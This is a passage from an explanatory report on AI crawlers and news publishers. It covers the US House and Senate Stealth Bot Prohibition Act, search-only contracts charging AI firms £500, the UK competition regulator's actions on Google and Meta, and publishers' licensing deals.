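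The word "proposed" avoids the main problem with New York's clause on "all uses and purposes". A company that used one crawler for both search and training would have to disclose both uses, but the bill would not require a separate crawler for each, which Kidron's clause 136 would have required in Britain.

The burden rule also applies to anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to deploy it, so an AI company could not escape it by hiring a contractor. The disguise rule does not include that wording. Neither rule clearly covers a company that buys a ready-made collection of articles from a broker, because by then the bot has already collected them.

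The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, could ask a court to stop violations and impose a penalty of up to $53,000 for each one, with the maximum rising with inflation. State attorneys general could also sue and seek damages for their residents. They would have to notify the FTC, and they could not sue a defendant over a violation while a federal case about it was pending. The bill gives publishers neither a right to sue nor the subpoena power they would have in New York.

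Like New York's, the bill does not define what counts as one violation. The law governing the FTC counts each day of some continuing violations separately, and a court might do the same here. The operator of a crawler that ran for 30 days would then face a maximum penalty of $1.59 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If each page counted as a violation, copying 5,000 articles could cost up to $265 million.

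The bill also does not explain what it means to "burden" a website, and it gives the FTC no power to write regulations defining the term. (Its passage on state lawsuits mentions regulations made under the bill, but this is probably a drafting mistake.) The FTC could publish guidance, but courts would not have to follow it. Operators might wait years for enough rulings to know where the limit is.

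The News/Media Alliance presents the bill as a single national standard, according to Stan (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*. The bill wouldn't create one, because it leaves state laws in force. If Governor Hochul signed New York's bill, operators would have to follow both the state and federal rules. Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed similar rules.

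The bill could also benefit British newspapers, because it covers websites outside the United States and many of the companies that build AI models are American. If one of these companies sent a disguised bot from California to The Sun's website, the FTC could find the company and collect a penalty far more easily than a British regulator could. American courts presume that US laws apply only within the United States, but in this case both the operator and its bot would be there.

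### The Senate version

On 18 November, Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a bill with the same name and main aim. According to *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, an EFF article by Daly and Noble (2026), the bill would require bots to identify themselves so that websites could block bad ones more easily.

Senator Wicker's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described bots as a threat to Americans' intellectual property, whereas Lee had emphasised in July that website owners did not know who was accessing their systems. Her description fits the House bill better, since that bill leaves copyright law as it is. An AI company that copied articles under its own name would comply with the House bill, whether or not it infringed copyright.

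Both chambers would have to pass the same text before the president could sign it. Most of the published objections are to specific wording in the House bill, so they apply to the Senate bill only if Wicker and Luján kept that wording.

### Four bots under the House text

The table applies the House bill to four bots that its supporters and critics have in mind.

| Bot | Burden rule | Disguise rule | Main uncertainty |
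|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler using a browser's name | Likely breach if it copies many pages | Likely breach | Whether "commercial" harm includes lost readers |
| Journalist's covert price checker | Unlikely breach at low volume | No breach unless generative AI is involved | How close a connection with AI is enough |
| Web archive that names itself | No breach | No breach | How fully it must describe future uses |
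| AI agent shopping for its user | Unlikely breach from one purchase | Possible breach | Who, if anyone, hid the bot "intentionally" |

The disguise rule fits the training crawler almost exactly. The FTC would have to prove intent, but a company that switched to a browser's name after a website blocked its declared bot, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, would struggle to call the change an accident. A broker that collected articles before it had any buyers might have a better defence, because it could say that it had not disguised its bot for use with generative AI.

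The FTC could still use the burden rule against the broker. Copying a whole archive overnight might slow the website, which would be a technical burden. The commercial burden is harder to assess. Publishers mostly fear that a chatbot trained on their articles will take their readers, but that harm would come from how a company later uses the articles. The bill refers to the manner in which the bot accesses the site, so a court might decide that later losses do not count.

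Whether later losses count also matters to journalists. For example, a reporter might want to know whether an online shop charges more in poorer areas. The reporter's bot identifies itself as a browser and makes 1,000 requests a day to check 50 products from 20 locations. A large shop would barely notice the traffic, but the published story might cost it sales. If those losses do not count, the reporter has little to fear. Counting them would strengthen both publishers' case against AI companies and the shop's complaint against the reporter.

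Whether the disguise rule applies could also depend on the reporter's software. The rule would not cover a conventional program that collected the prices, but it might cover an AI agent that operated the browser, and then nobody would have to show that the shop was harmed. Congress can hardly have meant to make the same investigation unlawful because the reporter used a newer tool.

A web archive can comply by naming its crawler and stating that it preserves pages for the public. People may later use those pages as evidence in court, but the archive should not have to predict this, because the bill covers only proposed uses. In practice, website operators may block the crawler once they know its name. An archive that then hid its identity would be operating a stealth bot, and it could also break the burden rule if it crawled heavily.

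Many archives are non-profits, which may give them some protection, because the FTC generally has no authority over genuine non-profits and the bill does not expand its jurisdiction. State attorneys general are not limited in this way.

The shopping agent is the hardest case. A user asks an AI assistant in a browser to buy a kettle, and the browser identifies itself to the shop by its usual name. The shop sees what looks like a human customer, but a generative AI service is choosing what to click. The disguise rule can apply even if no one is harmed. The developer could reply that the name is accurate because the browser is built on Chrome's software. It is unclear whether leaving the name unchanged counts as intentional concealment.

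The shopper might be responsible too. In the case of Perplexity's Comet browser, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon. Under the House bill, the shopper would also be "directing" a bot. One purchase is unlikely to burden Amazon, although an agent that ignores advertisements could cost it a little income. The developer might also be responsible, because the burden rule covers anyone who causes a stealth bot to be deployed. It would be fairer to put the duty on the developer alone, because the shopper can't usually control what information the software sends to a website.

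### Who supports the bill, and why

In the last days of September, the News/Media Alliance brought publishing executives to Washington to meet members of Congress and their staff. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill*, counted more than 300 publishers, while others counted 300 people, who could represent far fewer companies. Stan reported that the executives included Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, Debi Chirichella, president of Hearst Magazines, and Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co.

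*Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, lists The New York Times and the conservative channel Newsmax among the bill's backers, a political range as wide as that of the British papers. It also lists News Corp, the parent company of News UK, and Reddit, a discussion site whose users supply most of its content. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) published support from the Society of Composers & Lyricists.

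When the Senate bill appeared, 131 organisations signed a letter backing it. They came from dozens of US states and countries, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). The letter asked other senators to co-sponsor the bill, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

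Their main reason is competition. In a statement released by the News/Media Alliance, Lynch accused AI companies of using disguised bots to take journalism, then building systems that compete with the publishers. Like the British papers, the Alliance also hopes that disclosure will help create a market, and its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* describes the bill as a first step towards one.

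Supporters also argue that they have already tried the alternative. *Stop the Bad Bots*, an opinion piece in the Texas weekly San Saba News, said publishers cannot keep up with bots that pose as people and send their requests through hijacked home devices. The Alliance offers its members an editorial with nearly the same title to print or adapt, so articles like this one are better evidence of an organised campaign than of each local paper's experience.

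The argument about hijacked devices is also weaker than it looks. People who take over strangers' computers are already breaking the law, and a new law won't make them fill in a user-agent string honestly. Like the Hinds bill, the federal bill would probably affect established companies more than it affects these people.

### Objections to unmasking bots

Daly and Noble accept that aggressive bots can slow a website or take it offline, but they object to unmasking all bots in response. In July, writing about New York's bill, EFF had argued that technical measures could deal with overload without forcing anyone to give a name.

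*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) points out that under New York's bill, a company could disclose its identity, request pages 10,000 times a minute and still comply. The House bill would also allow this, because its burden rule covers only stealth bots. Supporters can answer that a newspaper would then know whom to block, and Daly and Noble agree that blocking would become easier. The bill would therefore help websites somewhat with overload, but it would not make it unlawful for bots that identify themselves to overload a site.

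EFF's examples from journalism are harder to answer. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated how Amazon favoured its own brands over competitors with higher ratings. Its crawlers identified themselves to Amazon as ordinary Firefox browsers so that it could see the search results a normal shopper would see. ProPublica, another non-profit newsroom, used a tool that imitated a customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

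Brown said such tests need a disguise because a shop that knows a researcher is checking whether it charges people different prices can change what it shows the researcher. Leaving out the researcher's name would not solve this, because the shop could still treat every declared bot differently from its customers. Brown also cited an analysis in which Re:Create, an advocacy coalition, raised the same concern about investigations into discrimination by algorithms.

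This objection is stronger against the federal bill than against New York's, because the federal bill protects Amazon's shop as well as newspapers. The burden rule would probably spare a small investigation, and Amazon could not sue under the bill. But the reporter would depend on how a court read "burden" and on the FTC and every state attorney general choosing not to act. Bailey and Vartanian expect some researchers to give up scraping rather than take the risk, which seems likely for those without a lawyer.

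Their best-known example does not show that anonymity was necessary. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal used scraping to help analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures from about 12,000 senior US officials. It found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries their agencies regulated. The bill would let the Journal collect such records under its own name. News Corp, which owns the Journal, evidently thinks its reporters could work under the bill.

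A related worry is that a website can block researchers once it has identified them. EFF recalled that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation there. The publishers reply that website owners should control access to their content. That is a good answer when the visitor wants free copies of articles a newspaper sells, but it is weak when the visitor is studying the website's own conduct, because the company would be choosing who may investigate it.

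The case for hidden archiving is weaker. The Internet Archive (2026), which joined the campaign against New York's bill, reported that AI companies' bots were straining its servers. Bailey, who works there, and Vartanian noted that its Wayback Machine has used crawlers to save more than a trillion web pages. The House bill would give the archive some protection as a website and impose a duty on it as a crawler's operator. An archive seldom needs to hide its purpose, but it may need to hide its name if a company or government wants to stop it from saving an embarrassing page before somebody deletes it.

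Security researchers often have to disguise their scanners, because the operator of a scam website can show a harmless page to any scanner they recognise. The House bill has no exception for these disguised visits, even if they damage only the scammer's business, though the FTC would be unlikely to sue over one.

The burden rule could also affect Privacy Badger, EFF's tool for helping users avoid the trackers that follow them around the web. EFF finds these trackers by crawling websites anonymously. Advertising companies can lose money when users avoid trackers, and the rule protects any "other internet service" as well as the website the bot visits. An advertising company could therefore complain about EFF's crawler if later losses count, but it would struggle to if only harm from the visits counts.

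Bailey and Vartanian also mentioned that the federal government scans websites for security threats. The bill is unlikely to stop this. Organisations sign up for the free scanning service, so they know who is visiting their sites. US courts also normally presume that a law about what a "person" may do does not cover the government.

Brown also gives commercial examples, in which brands hire contractors to find counterfeits, travel services collect fare data, and lawyers visit websites to gather evidence. A seller of fake handbags who saw a trademark lawyer's name in the server log would presumably remove the listings temporarily. The burden rule covers bots that a company causes others to deploy, so a business that buys such services would have to ask how its contractor collected the data.

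Bailey and Vartanian base their constitutional objection on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Bailey and Vartanian argue that Congress would likewise make people identify themselves before receiving public information.

The comparison is useful but not exact. The law in *Lamont* singled out political material and made people reveal their interest in it to the government. The House bill applies regardless of a page's content, and a bot would identify itself to the website, which can already require visitors to log in. But the government would still punish the failure to identify a bot, and the vague burden rule could make people afraid to collect information they have a right to read. Courts would be more likely to uphold a bill that stated clearly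 which harms it covered.

### What an exemption would fix

The House bill lists no exemptions. Adding one for journalism, research, archiving and security testing would answer most of the public-interest objections. The exemption would have to apply to both rules, or reporters could still break the law by using an AI agent.

An exemption for journalists and researchers would be difficult to draft. If it covered only recognised news organisations and universities, freelancers and volunteers would be left out. If a claim to be doing research were enough, an AI company could call its training crawler research. Congress could instead exempt a bot according to what it does, for instance if it collects no more than an investigation needs and nobody uses the copies in a commercial AI service. A website could not check this at the time, because an exempt bot could stay hidden, but the operator could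 keep records and show them to the FTC if challenged.

Publishers would lose little from this. Their own newsrooms investigate shops and social networks, and they object to companies that copy articles on a large scale to compete with them.

An exemption would leave other problems. Lawyers looking for counterfeits would need a separate one, and Congress may not want to extend that exemption to every company that checks a competitor's prices. Shopping agents would also need their own rule, perhaps one requiring developers to mark an agent's requests as automated without naming the user. The bill would have to limit excessive traffic from bots, whether or not they identified themselves, to answer EFF's point about overload. Congress could also define "burden", or let the FTC define it, because reporters outside the exemption would still need to know what it means.

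### Progress in Congress

Neither version appears to have reached a vote by early December 2026. The House bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced, and Brown found no further action in the official record two months later. The News/Media Alliance has been asking publishers to recruit co-sponsors, but its resource page lists only the original three.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Wicker and Luján introduced theirs less than seven weeks before that date, so they were probably preparing for the next Congress. Sponsors in both chambers would have to reintroduce the bill then, and could add an exemption and define "burden" before the committees took it up.

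## Whether knowing who runs a bot gets publishers paid

In August 2025 OpenAI's bots sent 1.6 million requests in a day to Trusted Reviews, a British gadget review site, and the site went down. Chris Dicker, chief executive of its owner, Candr Media, found out that the requests had come from OpenAI. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that he emailed the company, contacted its staff on LinkedIn and left messages on their mobile phones, but nobody replied. He later met one of the staff at an event, who told him to get in touch.

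ChatGPT sent the site about 300 visitors that day, one for every 5,300 requests. PPC Land (2026), which dates the crash to 16 August, reports 603 visitors from all AI services. Candr's hosting company warned that it would have to charge Candr more to cover the extra load.

In their letter to Burnham, the newspapers predicted that AI companies would have an incentive to strike fair deals once website owners could see who was taking their content. Dicker could see that the bots were OpenAI's, and robots.txt already instructed them to stay out, but he couldn't reach anyone by phone.

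### A £500 bill for an AI company

In June 2026 Trusted Reviews and 30 other British websites launched "search-only contracts", additions to their terms and conditions that let search engines index a page but charge AI companies for other uses. The contracts come from the Movement for an Open Web, a group that James Rosewell and Tim Cowen founded in 2020 to oppose Google's plans for online advertising.

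Any website can use the contract free of charge by linking to it from its robots.txt file, its terms or the foot of its pages. Helicopter Investor's *Search Only Terms Contract* contains the full text as one trade website uses it, and Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, explained how publishers hope to collect the money. If the newspaper with the swimming pool article adopted the contract, it would work like this:

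1. An AI company's bot requests the article. The contract treats the request as acceptance, so the company immediately owes a £500 access fee.
2. The paper waives the fee if the company uses the article only for search indexing, or if the visitor is a person reading for non-commercial reasons. The waiver ends if the company trains a model on the article or uses it in a chatbot's answer.
3. The paper asks the company's chatbot about the pool. If the answer cites the article, the paper saves it as evidence and sends an invoice.
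4. If the company does not pay, the paper writes to it, allows at least 14 days for a reply, and then starts a claim on a government website for about £50. Claims of up to £10,000 can go to the small claims track of the county court, where people normally represent themselves.
5. If the paper wins and the company still does not pay, the paper can send bailiffs to its offices. Ponsford suggested that they could take the £5,500 sleep pods from Google's new London headquarters.

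Press reports gave the fee as £500 per article, but under Helicopter Investor's text, each company owes £500 per 24-hour period, however many pages it takes. Trusted Reviews gets about 200,000 bot visits a day. If each visit took one article, a per-article fee would come to £100 million a day, which a judge would be unlikely to award. Under the 24-hour wording, 20 companies scraping the site would owe a total of £10,000 a day.

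It is unclear whether anyone has paid. In mid-June Dicker had not decided whether to send invoices, but Rosewell said in MediaCat's *Publishers take on gen-AI giants… with CCJs* that Dicker had sent some by 1 July. Rosewell had revived an old blog to test the contract and billed Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Grok, xAI's chatbot. He expected court cases to be public by September, but no payment or court claim appears to have been reported by early December.

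### Why a court might not enforce the bill

The publishers chose contract law to avoid arguing about copyright. An AI company can argue that nobody owns the fact that a pool is closing, but that is no defence if it agreed to pay for the article. The publisher therefore has to show that the AI company agreed.

English courts can hold people to terms they have not read if the business did enough to bring the terms to their notice, and a business has to do more when a term is harsher. In the 1980s a picture library charged an advertising agency £5 a day for each photograph it returned late, nearly £3,800 in total. The charge was in the printed conditions on the delivery note, but the library had not drawn attention to it, and the Court of Appeal awarded a much smaller sum. A £500 fee behind a link in robots.txt could face the same objection.

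A parking case is more encouraging for the publishers. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park. The signs were large, and the court found the charge proportionate to the operator's legitimate interest in managing the spaces. A search-only contract similarly allows some uses for free and charges for others. Its drafters also called the £500 an access price that the website usually waives, presumably because English courts can strike out excessive penalties for breaking a contract but seldom interfere with a price.

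A bot, unlike a motorist, cannot be expected to notice a sign. The American law firm Proskauer has asked who is accepting the terms when an AI agent acts for somebody. An English court would probably treat the bot's actions as those of the company running it, but would still ask whether anyone there had a fair chance to see the contract. A publisher could provide that chance by sending the company a copy.

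Evidence may be a bigger problem. A chatbot that cites the pool article has had access to its contents, but the AI company may have bought a copy from a scraping firm without ever visiting the newspaper's website. The contract presumes that the publisher's count of visits is correct, and it requires the AI company to prove that it did not use the content if the publisher's watermark appears in an AI system's output. But these clauses bind the company only if it accepted the contract, which is what the publisher is trying to prove.

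Dicker has considered billing the scraping firms themselves. He named ten to Ponsford, including Bright Data and Exa, so he already knows of some without a disclosure law. A law that made every scraper identify itself would give him more companies to invoice, but each could still dispute the contract.

The wording is also very broad. Helicopter Investor covers the helicopter business, and its contract waives the fee for people only if their use is non-commercial. Under a literal reading, a helicopter dealer who looked up an article for work would owe £500. This might make a judge doubt that anyone agrees to such terms by opening a page.

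A judge can also move a complicated case out of the small claims track, and a publisher that then lost could have to pay the AI company's legal costs. Bailiffs can take only the debtor's property, and the property in Britain may belong to a British subsidiary while an American company runs the crawler. The contract defines "Google" to include every company connected with it, but that doesn't make a separate company liable if it never accepted the contract.

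A publisher might still win because the company ignored the claim. A court can then give judgment without deciding whether the contract is valid, although the company could ask it to reopen the case. The win would be useful publicity but would not show that the next publisher could rely on the same terms.

The contract's supporters hope that many small claims will push AI companies into negotiating. PPC Land quoted a LinkedIn user who imagined 500 publishers each filing a £10,000 claim every month. That would be £60 million a year, less than 0.3% of the £21.5 billion that Press Gazette estimates Google took from UK advertisers last year. Answering 6,000 claims a year might bother the companies more than the money. But Rosewell told MediaCat that he was "not holding my breath for my 500 quid", and only 31 sites had the contract at its launch.

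### Google and the cost of refusing a known crawler

Google's search crawler identifies itself, and any website can check that it is genuine. A newspaper could therefore block it today, but the paper's pages would disappear from Google's search results as their listings expired.

Until this year, the main way for a paper to stay out of Google's AI Overviews was to block Google's search crawler, because the same crawler supplied them. A paper could use the Google-Extended setting in robots.txt to keep its articles out of some AI training, but this did not cover the summaries. It could also hide the preview text under its headline, but that would have made its search listing less attractive to readers.

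The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google in the United States, claiming that Google illegally makes publishers supply content for AI Overviews in return for appearing in search. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews lead people to search more, which gives websites new chances to be found.

An experiment published in June suggests that publishers lose more than they gain from AI summaries. According to MediaCat, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tracked over 1,000 people in the US who used Google with AI Overviews switched on or off. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, or about 40%. This is better evidence than the Pew figures because the researchers controlled who saw the summaries. They found no fall in clicks on adverts, so Google has little financial reason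 to remove the summaries.

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The CMA could do this because it had already given Google "strategic market status", which allows the regulator to set rules for how a powerful digital company behaves. PPC Land reported that Google launched a switch for this in Search Console, the service website owners use to manage their search listings. In February a senior Google executive had called the change "a huge engineering project".

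The order forbids Google from ranking publishers lower in its search results for opting out. It does not require Google to pay those who stay in, as the launch statement in the Professional Publishers Association's *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches ‘Search only Contract’ over AI Harvesting* acknowledged. The association represents magazines and backs the search-only contract. Publishers had always known who ran Google's crawler, but they got the choice to opt out because a regulator had power over Google.

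The opt-out is also less useful to one publisher than to all of them together. If the paper with the swimming pool article opts out, Google can still write its summary from other sources. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole summary, not just one source, so the paper shouldn't expect an opt-out to bring back all its lost clicks. It would also lose any readers who might have followed a link in the summary.

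At Press Gazette's AI conference on 30 June, publishers heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried the opt-out. But Google had reportedly threatened to exclude any publisher that opted out from its trial of paid AI partnerships, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. The CMA's ban on retaliation protects a publisher's place in search, but does not seem to oblige Google to offer an AI deal to one that has opted out.

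### The prisoner's dilemma

By August Google was offering confidential deals to most major UK news publishers. Ponsford (2026) reported in *The prisoner's dilemma* that the deals covered AI training, AI Mode and "grounding", which means using current articles to support an AI system's answers. In return publishers got money and a little traffic. Many were complaining about Google at industry events while signing its deals in private.

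One of Ponsford's sources compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform they get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

The table applies the idea to two rival newspapers and shows how much each would gain in a year. **All the figures are invented.**

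| | Paper B refuses | Paper B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper A refuses** | A gains £5m, B gains £5m | A gains £1m, B gains £6m |
| **Paper A signs** | A gains £6m, B gains £1m | A gains £2m, B gains £2m |

If The Guardian and The Sun both refuse to sign, Google has no good substitute for their articles and has to offer each £5 million. If only one signs, that paper gets Google's money and some of its rival's readers. If both sign, Google can pay them less because it does not depend on either.

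Suppose you run Paper A. If Paper B refuses, you gain £6 million by signing and £5 million by refusing. If Paper B signs, you gain £2 million by signing and £1 million by refusing. Either way, you are £1 million better off signing, and so is Paper B. You both sign and get £2 million each, when you could each have had £5 million if you had both refused.

The dilemma depends on the £5 million in the top left of the table, which is what each paper would earn if they all refused. Nobody knows whether Google would pay more in that case. It might rely on the BBC, foreign publishers or official websites instead, and leave the papers with nothing. If a joint refusal earned each paper only £1 million, they would be right to sign, and their problem would be that Google didn't need them enough to pay more.

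Real publishers also have an advantage over the two suspects, since they deal with Google year after year and can talk to each other. People often cooperate in repeated games because they can punish anyone who cheats. But they have to know who cheated, which is hard when deals are secret. The Hinds bill would make Google say what its crawler was for, but publishers could still hide from each other that they had agreed to let it in. An outright agreement to boycott Google could also break competition law.

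Publishers have started to organise in less risky ways. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, which is writing standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* described how the non-profit Really Simple Licensing has set up an organisation to license many publishers' work together. If enough publishers joined, an AI company could not easily play one off against another. Dicker says the big AI companies have so far refused to consider collective licences.

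Google denies that it is taking content it should have paid for. It argued in a policy paper on AI in the United States that training on publicly available web content should remain legal, but that responsible developers should let websites refuse through robots.txt. Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that Google was also testing partnerships with websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers. Google is in effect offering to pay for some live retrieval, while training stays free unless a website objects.

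Google executives said in 2025 that the web was thriving. A few months later, while fighting a possible break-up of its advertising business in court, Google said that the open web was "already in rapid decline", as Fortune (2025) reported. Publishers might therefore reasonably prefer cash to clicks as part of their payment.

### Meta's scraping clause

In October Meta tried to get permission to scrape publishers' websites through the terms that businesses accept to use its services. According to the CMA (2026), the terms could let Meta collect content from these businesses' websites and use it to develop and provide its products, including AI features. The businesses would have no say in whether or how Meta used it. A newspaper that promoted the pool story on Facebook might have given Meta the right to copy the full article from the paper's website.

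In its new terms, Meta told publishers that it would collect their content and roughly why, which is much of what the Hinds bill would require. The early notice let publishers protest before the terms took effect. But a paper that objected would presumably have had to stop using Meta's services, and many papers rely on Facebook and Instagram to reach readers.

The News Media Association called the plan a "shameless landgrab attempt", according to InPublishing. On 22 October the association asked the CMA to secure an immediate pause. WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, asked Meta to suspend the clause for news publishers and negotiate a fair framework for using their journalism.

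Meta had planned to introduce the terms on 30 October. After the CMA intervened, Meta postponed them until 20 November, then paused them on 28 October to consult industry groups. The CMA still opened an investigation two days later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* that Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026) sets out that the regulator must establish whether Meta dominates a market in the UK and, if so, whether its terms abuse that position. The investigation covers both the terms already in force and the revised ones, so Meta could not end it by dropping the revisions. The CMA expects to gather evidence until January 2027. According to Rijo's *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*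 (2026), Meta could be fined up to 10% of its turnover.

The CMA had to use general competition law because it has not given Meta the special status that let it write rules for Google. In spring 2027 it will next consider which companies should have that status. For now publishers have won a delay, and Meta could still bring the clause back. The CMA has no duty to make Meta pay for articles, and a ruling against the terms might let publishers refuse Meta's crawler without bringing them closer to a deal.

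### Publishers that block bots and sell licences

Some publishers get paid. Le Monde has licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that let their chatbots use its journalism to answer questions. Tobin reported that the licences had brought in "significant" new revenue, from the AI companies and from readers who discovered the paper through a chatbot and subscribed. The paper did not say how much.

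Le Monde also blocks bots without a licence, using software that looks for behaviour no human reader would show. The software can lead an unwanted bot into a maze of decoy pages, which wastes its computing power and keeps it away from real articles. News UK, whose parent company has deals with OpenAI and Meta, follows a similar policy.

These examples fit the newspapers' argument that free copying weakens the market for licences, but they don't show that blocking caused the deals. Le Monde is France's best-known newspaper and might have got the deals anyway. Trusted Reviews works with Cloudflare and TollBit to control bots but has no comparable income. It has far less money for lawyers than Le Monde, and readers could find a substitute for its phone reviews more easily than for Le Monde.

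The kind of content probably matters too. Dicker told Ponsford that AI companies scrape guides and explainers once or twice and then try to replace the website they came from. A guide to choosing a television may stay useful for years, so a company that has copied it has little reason to pay for another visit. But a newspaper publishes new material every day, and if it can keep unlicensed bots out, an AI company that wants that material has to negotiate. Google's interest in "freshness" suggests that it values new material, although it already has access through search.

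Meta's behaviour shows how much getting paid depends on a publisher's bargaining power. Le Monde and the other publishers all knew who Meta was, yet Meta pays Le Monde for a licence, while its October terms could have let it use the others' articles for free.

Publishers that cannot get a deal can sue. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by 2 November US newspapers had sued Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine, and Canadian publishers had sued Anthropic. Lawsuits can produce much larger sums than a £500 invoice. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The books' authors knew whom to sue and had evidence of what the company had copied. A newspaper whose articles reached an AI company through a broker may not know whom to sue or have evidence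 of what was copied.

Disclosure could help publishers more against scrapers than in their dealings with Google or Meta. Dicker complained that AI companies turn down licences and then buy the same publishers' content from scrapers. If Le Monde can identify those scrapers, it can block them, leaving AI companies that want its articles with fewer ways to avoid paying it. Le Monde's existing customers would also have less reason to question paying for what their competitors get from a broker.
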